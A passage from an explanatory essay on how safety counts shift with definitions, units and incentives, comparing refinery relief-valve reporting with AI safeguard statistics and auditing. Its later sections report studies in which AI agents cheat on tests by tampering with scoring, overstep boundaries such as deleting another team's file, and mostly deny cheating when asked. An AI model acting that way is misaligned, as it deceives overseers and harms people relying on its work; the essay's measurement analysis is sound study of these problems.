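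It is hard to say which effect is stronger in a real plant. Levari and colleagues controlled how common the dots were, but their participants were not operating hazardous equipment. Vaughan studied real decisions in great detail, but in one organisation and with knowledge of the disaster that followed. A plant where trips have become more common should worry about both effects. If trips have become rare, the plant should consider that the count may not show all of the improvement.

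People also tend to miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005 that people looking for an object in a cluttered image missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, and 30% of the time when only 1% did. A reviewer who reads thousands of mostly harmless chatbot conversations might therefore miss more of the harmful ones while becoming stricter about the doubtful ones.

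### Automated labels

A classifier that scores each request separately, with fixed settings, does not become stricter when harmful requests are rare. The same requests can still produce a different count if the developer retrains the classifier on labels from people whose standards have changed, or replaces it with a new version.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, whether certain numbers were prime. The March version said yes to 97.6% of them and the June version to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all the numbers in the test were prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version called most of those prime too, so it had not been good at the task either. Even so, anyone who had used "GPT-4" to count primes would have seen the total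 fall sharply while the numbers stayed the same.

These were early models poorly suited to the task, and current models are far better at arithmetic. But a newer model can be more accurate and still have a different threshold for classifying a request as suspicious rather than harmless.

A developer can also reproduce the effect found in Levari and colleagues' experiments by accident. Suppose its reviewers have time for 1,000 conversations a day, so it flags the 1,000 with the highest misuse scores. If misuse falls by half, the system still flags 1,000 conversations, but more of them are harmless. The count then reflects how many conversations the reviewers can read rather than how much misuse occurs.

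### Fifty attempts, or one

The written definition and the way people apply it can both stay the same while the unit changes. If someone rewords a forbidden question 50 times and the safeguard blocks every version, the total depends on what the developer counts and on how the person goes about it:

| How the person makes 50 attempts | Blocked requests | Conversations with a block | Accounts with a block |
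|---|---|---|---|
| In one conversation | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| In a new conversation each time | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| In a new conversation each time, from ten accounts | 50 | 50 | 10 |

A developer that switched from counting requests to counting accounts could report a fall from 50 to 1 for the person in the top row. Blocked requests measure how often the safeguard blocks something, while accounts come closer to the number of people involved. No unit gives that number exactly, as the bottom row shows.

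A unit can also change in size while keeping its name. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had sent NCMEC 947 reports about 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024, and 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces in the first half of 2025. The number of reports rose 79-fold, but the number of pieces rose only 23-fold, because an average report covered 3.4 pieces in the earlier period and about one in the later. Greater use of ChatGPT or better detection may explain much of both increases, but a headline based on reports would have overstated the growth in content more than threefold. Readers can see this only because OpenAI published both counts.

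Anthropic changed how it calculated the figures for its constitutional classifiers. The 0.38% for the first generation was the increase in refusals over an unprotected model in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 conversations, and Anthropic said the increase was not statistically significant. The 0.05% for the next generation was a share of all queries.

Its figures for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 are also hard to compare, because the Fable 5 figure counts sessions with at least one trigger, while the 5.1 figure counts cyber interventions per session. A session with ten interventions counts once in the Fable 5 figure and ten times in the 5.1 figure.

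A policy change can also alter the count. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to companies more than 50% owned by firms from unsupported regions, such as China, wherever those companies operate. The number of accounts it banned doubled between the first and second halves of that year. The new rule probably explains little of the increase, because it applies to companies and most accounts belong to individuals.

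Nothing suggests that either developer chose these units to mislead. Different teams wrote for different readers, and each figure made sense where it appeared.

### Counting one year twice

When an organisation changes a definition on a known date, it can preserve the trend by counting one year under both versions. Suppose a company finds 120 events in the overlap year under the old definition and 90 under the new one. The next year it uses only the new definition and finds 99. To compare that figure with the older ones, it can calculate:

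**99 × (120 ÷ 90) = 132**

Someone who put 99 next to the previous year's 120 would report a fall of 17.5%. On a consistent basis, events rose by 10%.

The calculation is valid only if the ratio between the two counts stays the same, which means the events that only the old definition covers must grow or shrink in proportion to the rest. Suppose all 30 of those events were acid spills. If they rose by 10% along with everything else, there would be 33 the next year, and the old definition would give 132 events in total. But if the company closed its acid unit, the old definition would give 99, and if acid spills doubled to 60, it would give 159.

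The ratio is also uncertain when it comes from a single year. With 120 events, chance could easily have moved the share that met the new definition from 75% to anywhere between about 67% and 83%. The converted figure would then lie between about 119 and 147, so the apparent 10% rise might not be real. A plant with four events a year has too few to use this method.

Such a plant can instead reclassify its old events one by one. This works well when the new definition is narrower. A company that recorded a 500 kg acid spill in 2019 needed the weight to choose a tier, so it has the weight on file and can remove the spill from its Tier 2 total for that year. If the new definition is wider, the old records may be missing the events it adds. Before 2016, the standard gave companies no reason to keep a complete list of nitrogen releases, so few are likely to have one.

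An AI developer that stores its traffic can easily count the same month's demands by request, by conversation and by account. It can also run an old and a new classifier on the same requests, but this misses some of the effect of changing classifiers, because people who are refused may reword the question and try again.

An overlap year does not help when judgement changes gradually, because the old standard has no end date. By the time anyone suspects a change, the people who would have to apply the old standard may no longer remember it.

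## Checks that keep a count informative

An overlap year shows how a new definition changes a count, but not whether staff recorded every demand or classified each one fairly. Checking that requires evidence that the people judged by the count did not produce. At a plant, this could be an electronic log or a repair order. For an AI developer, it could be a random sample of the requests that its safeguards let through.

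### Automatic logs of relief device releases

Since January 30, 2019, a federal air pollution rule, 40 CFR 63.648(j), has required US refineries to monitor many of their relief devices with electronic systems that identify a release, record its time and duration, and alert operators immediately. A motion detector on the valve stem or a pressure monitor on the piping can do this. J. J. Keller Compliance Network reproduces the rule's text.

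Refineries must count each device's releases every calendar year, estimate how much pollutant escaped, and analyse the cause of each release within 45 days. Three kinds of release violate the rule:

- any release that resulted from operator error or poor maintenance
- a second release from the same device within three calendar years, with the same root cause in the same equipment
- a third release from the same device within three calendar years, whatever the cause

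Such a log records a lift even if the operators find it too ordinary to report. But the refinery still decides what caused it. Suppose a device releases gas in 2025 because a level gauge failed, and again in 2026 for what may be the same reason. The second release is a violation if the refinery blames the gauge again, but if it blames a sudden change in the feed, there is no violation until a third release.

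In 2024 the EPA removed another such choice by ending the exemption for releases caused by *force majeure*, an event beyond the refinery's control such as a natural disaster. Until then, these releases did not count towards the limits. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2024) explains that owners could choose how to categorise causes, and that some might use the exemption to avoid violations and disruptive repairs. The agency had also found fewer releases than it expected in reports from refineries in Texas and Louisiana.

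Opponents of the change replied that three years of data was too little to judge rare events, and that companies were evidently not abusing an exemption they hardly used. Both sides relied on the refineries' own reports, which show how often refineries claimed the exemption but not whether the claims were justified.

The stricter rule gives a refinery one more reason to keep an earlier release off the record, because a third release is now a violation even if a hurricane caused it. EPA says it will consider a company's good-faith efforts when deciding whether to act.

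The rule leaves out devices whose releases all go to a flare or back into the process. That makes sense for air pollution, but a lift into a flare is still a demand. If a refinery connects a device to its flare, that device's lifts drop out of the count even though pressure control has not improved. Monitoring rules also do little good if a plant omits devices from its list, as Valero did at Benicia.

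The 2024 terms were still in the rule in September 2025, but their future is uncertain. Harvard Law School's *Petroleum Refinery Sector Rule (NESHAPs / NSPS)* lists the rule as slated for rollback and says the EPA announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the 2024 changes. The EPA's announcement names eight other industries but not refineries, although the agency said it would evaluate further rules.

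One of the eight is organic chemical manufacturing, whose rule has nearly the same terms for relief devices but later compliance dates. The government's online text, eCFR's *Standards*, shows those terms still in force in August 2026. The president had exempted more plants from pollution limits under that rule in July, according to *Trump Administration Hands Out Unlawful Air Pollution Exemptions to More Petrochemical Facilities* (2026) by the Environmental Integrity Project, which campaigns against the exemptions.

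### Comparing reports with other records

When a relief valve lifts, it usually leaves traces in several places. The control system stores the pressure readings, the flare's meter may show a surge, and a maintenance team may get an order to repair the valve if it leaks afterwards. An auditor can list every time the pressure passed a valve's set point and look for a matching incident report. This *reconciliation* finds unreported events and can also expose doubtful classifications, such as a trip that staff dismissed as a false alarm even though a second sensor showed high pressure.

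Two incomplete lists can even give an estimate of the events missing from both. Suppose a plant's incident reports show 30 lifts in a year and its maintenance orders show 40, with 20 lifts on both lists. Staff therefore reported half of the lifts that led to a repair. If they also reported half of the others, the 30 reported lifts are half of the total:

**estimated total = 30 × 40 ÷ 20 = 60 lifts**

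The two lists contain 50 different lifts, so about ten more are missing from both. With numbers this small, the true total could plausibly be from about 50 to 70. The estimate also assumes that the lists are independent, but a violent lift is more likely than a gentle one both to damage the valve and to prompt a report. This makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

Stored data can have gaps too. Many control systems save a reading only at intervals or when it changes by a set amount, so a brief lift may not appear. Staff may have bypassed the sensor during a start-up, or the company may have deleted the older readings. If staff know that auditors look at repair orders, they can describe a repair after a lift as routine servicing.

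In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the emissions that American chemical plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, a national register, with an outside source, the concentrations measured by the EPA's air monitors. The monitors did not always show the large reductions that companies had reported. Air monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and other plants, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but does not prove that a report is false.

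De Marchi and Hamilton also looked at the first digits of the reported figures. In many kinds of data, 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common. The reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not follow the expected pattern.

### Releases just below the limit

If engineers have lowered their estimates slightly to get below 50 kg, the combined records may show it, as the English ambulance services' response times did. Small releases are more common than large ones, so in accurate records the number of releases should decline gradually with size. A *bunching test* checks for this by comparing the number of releases just below the 50 kg reporting limit with the number just above it.

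Suppose an industry has records of 100 releases estimated at between 45 and 55 kg. A gradual decline in frequency with size might put 53 of them below 50 kg and 47 above. If the records show 65 below and 35 above, about 12 releases may have been moved below the 50 kg limit. Chance would produce a split at least this lopsided only about 1% of the time. At a single plant with ten such releases, chance alone would put seven or more below the limit almost a quarter of the time. The test is therefore much more useful for an industry or a large company than for one site.

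Economists found this pattern in emissions reports from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues report that many of the auditors' readings for particulates, such as dust and soot, were just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but independent teams sent by the researchers to measure again found that 59% did.

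The second measurement was important because bunching can have innocent causes. A factory may buy a filter designed to just meet the limit. Nobody can plan a gas leak of 49 kg, but accidental releases can also bunch, because a spill from a standard drum has a standard size and engineers round their estimates.

The test also needs records of releases above and below the limit. Published Tier 1 and Tier 2 figures contain hardly any releases below it, so an outsider could look only for a shortage just above it. A company can run the full test if it keeps smaller releases in its Tier 3 records. Even then, an engineer who knew about the test could defeat it by choosing inputs that gave 35 kg instead of 49.

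Plants that fall below a threshold may also stop reporting. Lori Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this could explain as much as 40% of the decline in reported toxic releases in Massachusetts. The threshold there applies to how much of a chemical a plant uses, so a plant could stop reporting while still releasing some of it.

### Whether outsiders should see the count

Keeping demand counts out of bonuses and league tables removes much of the reason to distort them. But it also leaves regulators and neighbours with less information, and the CSB has argued that they need more.

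The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014) examines a California refinery fire after which about 15,000 people sought medical treatment. The Board wrote that the public has an important role in monitoring safety. It cited advice from the Center for Chemical Process Safety that publishing results keeps senior managers committed, because they will have to answer for a decline. It also criticised the American Petroleum Institute's RP 754 for relying on events too rare to show a trend, and for lacking standard leading indicators that would allow comparisons between sites.

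In 2012 the Board had already found that the standard's public reports would not let people evaluate individual sites. According to ISHN's *CSB gives petroleum institute a passing grade on safety indicators* (2012), companies had to publish only relatively rare, serious events. The Board had asked the United Steelworkers union to develop the standard with API, but the union had withdrawn because it considered the committee unbalanced.

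The U.S. Chemical Safety Board closed its recommendation in October 2022 as an "Acceptable Alternative Action". In its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), the Board accepted that the standard has indicators for national reporting and for use at individual sites. It said one expectation was not met, because the committee had no regulators, environmental groups or community leaders. The Board did not say whether it now thought outsiders could judge a site.

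Tier 3 counts still can't be compared between companies because, as API pointed out, each company defines its own. Publishing them wouldn't change that, and it would put pressure on managers to lower the counts. The Board's argument is much stronger for Tier 1 and Tier 2 events, which have common definitions and which neighbours have an obvious interest in knowing about.

As a compromise, Norway's regulator collects indicators directly from companies, publishes an annual report on the industry, and uses the results to decide which problems need attention. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board says the regulator saw a fall in offshore hydrocarbon leaks between 2007 and 2010, but considered it too soon to identify trends at the eight onshore facilities. Companies still have a reason to look good to the regulator, but the regulator, unlike a newspaper reader, can ask for the underlying records.

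A plant could also publish how complete its reporting is. In the reconciliation example, staff had reported 20 of the 40 lifts that appeared in maintenance orders, or 50%. A manager who wants to raise that figure has a reason to encourage staff to report even embarrassing lifts. But the manager could also raise it by keeping unreported lifts out of the maintenance orders, so the auditor should sometimes check reports against a different set of records.

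### Estimating what an AI safeguard missed

A count of blocked requests is more informative if the developer also publishes the number of requests it received and the results of two random samples. A sample of blocked requests gives the safeguard's precision, and a sample of allowed requests shows how much the safeguard missed.

Meta, which owns Facebook, has long published a similar measure called *prevalence*, the estimated share of all content views that were of forbidden material. The estimate is based on people's review of a random sample. For the third quarter of 2020, Meta estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views on Facebook were of hate speech, and it acted on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech. By the second quarter of 2021, it was acting on 31.5 million pieces, while prevalence had fallen to about 5 views in 10,000. Readers could not have determined from the number of pieces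 acted on alone whether Facebook users were seeing more hate speech or less.

Measuring prevalence also guards against a misleading success rate. Meta said in 2020 that it had found about 95% of the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it. But in 2021 the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed an internal document with an estimate that the company might be acting on as little as 3% to 5% of the hate speech on Facebook. Both figures could be right, because the 95% covers only the hate speech Meta acted on.

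An AI developer could make the same kind of estimate. Suppose it receives 10 million requests in a month and blocks 50,000. Its reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen blocked requests and 20,000 randomly chosen ones that got through:

| | Requests | Reviewed | Found harmful | Estimated harmful | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 50,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 20,000 | 18,500–21,500 |
| Let through | 9,950,000 | 20,000 | 12 | about 6,000 | 3,100–10,400 |
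| All | 10,000,000 | 21,000 | 412 | about 26,000 | 23,000–31,000 |

The safeguard therefore stopped about 77% of the harmful requests, with a plausible range of 65% to 87%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 12 harmful requests that got through, because each represents about 500 in the full traffic.

The estimate of 26,000 does not depend on the safeguard's threshold. If the developer made the threshold stricter and blocks doubled, the same traffic should still give an estimate of about 26,000, so readers could see that misuse had not doubled.

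But the result depends heavily on the reviewers. If they wrongly labeled one in 2,000 harmless requests as harmful, they would mislabel about ten in the sample of 20,000, which would be most of the 12 they found. A second reviewer should check every request labeled harmful. Reviewers' standards can also change over time, and a developer can limit this by mixing in some requests from earlier months and checking whether they get the same labels.

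Random sampling works badly when harm is very rare. In the earlier example of a medium threshold, 150 harmful requests got through among 100 million. A random sample of 20,000 would have only a 3% chance of including any of them. If the sample contained none, the developer could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 15,000 had got through.

Reviewers can improve on this by reading more of the requests that the classifier scored as suspicious but did not block. Suppose 120 of the 150 missed requests are among the 100,000 unblocked requests with the highest scores. Reading 20,000 of those would turn up about 24 harmful requests, which is enough for a useful estimate. This sample would provide no information about the other 30, which the classifier scored as innocent and may have come from the most skilful users.

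The same approach would settle how many of Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026 were mistakes. The total could be anywhere from 42,000 to about 1.2 million, depending on how many unappealed bans were wrong. If reviewers rechecked 1,000 randomly chosen unappealed bans, they should find about 106 mistakes if the high figure is right and none if the low figure is right.

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the online services it covers to report indicators of the accuracy and "possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Very large platforms must give the accuracy figures separately for each official EU language. The act does not prescribe a formula, so a company can base its error rate on decisions it later reversed. Such a rate omits errors that users never appealed and all the harmful material the software missed.

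### Tests with known harmful requests

When harm is too rare to sample, a developer can add harmful requests to the traffic and count how many get through. These *seeded tests* measure the true positive rate directly because the testers already know that the requests they added are harmful.

Covert tests of American airport security revealed failures that the count of guns found had not shown. Screeners found 2,212 guns in carry-on bags in 2014. The next year, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. The investigators probably knew more about the procedures than an ordinary passenger would, so the 96% failure rate likely overstates the share of all weapons that screeners missed.

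Seeded tests can also check an estimate from random samples. Suppose the developer with 10 million requests adds 500 harmful ones and its safeguard blocks 430 of them, or 86%. It had already estimated that 20,000 of the ordinary requests it blocked were harmful. Dividing 20,000 by 86% gives a total of about 23,300 harmful requests, compared with the 26,000 estimated from the samples. The gap could be because real users' harmful requests are harder to recognise than the testers', but it is small enough to be chance.

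A developer can get an excellent score by testing its safeguard on attacks the safeguard already recognises, or by training the classifier on the test set. Outsiders should therefore write at least some of the test requests, keep them secret until the test and replace them regularly.

### A public tracker of cheating

Gray Swan, an AI security company, uses secret tests to measure how often AI agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, tests 20 models for cheating and reports the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios.

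*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios set in 11 simulated environments, with each model attempting every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was using. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

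Because every model faces the same scenarios, a developer cannot improve its score by changing a definition or choosing a different unit. But small differences mean little, because a model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%. Two scenarios would therefore be enough to explain the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 8.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios, which is hard to attribute to an unlucky choice of scenarios.

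Measured cheating rates also depend on who checks and how. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites two earlier audits of cybersecurity tests, which found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis had 22 models attempt 23 tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. The models passed 41.5% of the time, so this was about 15% of all runs. Strict instructions not to cheat reduced the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more.

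Just asking the agents would not work. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

The tracker cannot verify developers' reports of their own incidents. Gray Swan tests models in its own scenarios, so its results don't show whether OpenAI's list of 19 cases is complete or how an unreleased model behaves inside the company. Developers may also train models to behave well in situations that resemble the tests. Keeping the exact scenarios secret makes this harder, but developers still know roughly what the tracker measures.

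### Auditors and who pays them

Checking a developer's own records requires someone with access to them. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will have to check.

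With enough access, an auditor could recount banned accounts from the logs, check that staff applied the same definition all year, and read the cases that employees flagged but the company did not publish. The auditor could not count events that nobody logged. An audit may also leave the definitions unexamined. In 2022 the accounting firm EY concluded that Meta had fairly stated its moderation figures for the last quarter of 2021. The finding was good evidence that Meta had followed its own method, but not that its definition of hate speech was the right one.

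Auditors also have a reason to please the company that hires them. In Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their own auditors, Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy. For a randomly chosen group of plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other teams repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a pollution reading as within the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

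The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. The six AI companies are to hire their own auditors, as the Gujarat plants did before the experiment. A large accounting firm may have more reputation to lose than a small pollution laboratory, but repeating a sample of the firm's checks would be a better safeguard than relying on its concern for its reputation.

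The United States may be weakening such checks on chemical plants. A 2024 rule required plants that had reported an accident to get an independent audit. AIHA (2026) says the EPA proposed in February 2026 either to drop this requirement or to limit it to plants with two accidents in five years. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, the proposal would also remove the "cooling-off" period between auditing a plant and working for it, and end any remaining audits after ten years.

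The 2024 requirement covers few plants, and limiting audits to those with two accidents would exempt most of them, since far fewer plants have had two reportable accidents in five years than have had one. It would also give a plant that had reported one accident a new reason not to report the next, the same problem as with the Bay Area rule on relief devices.
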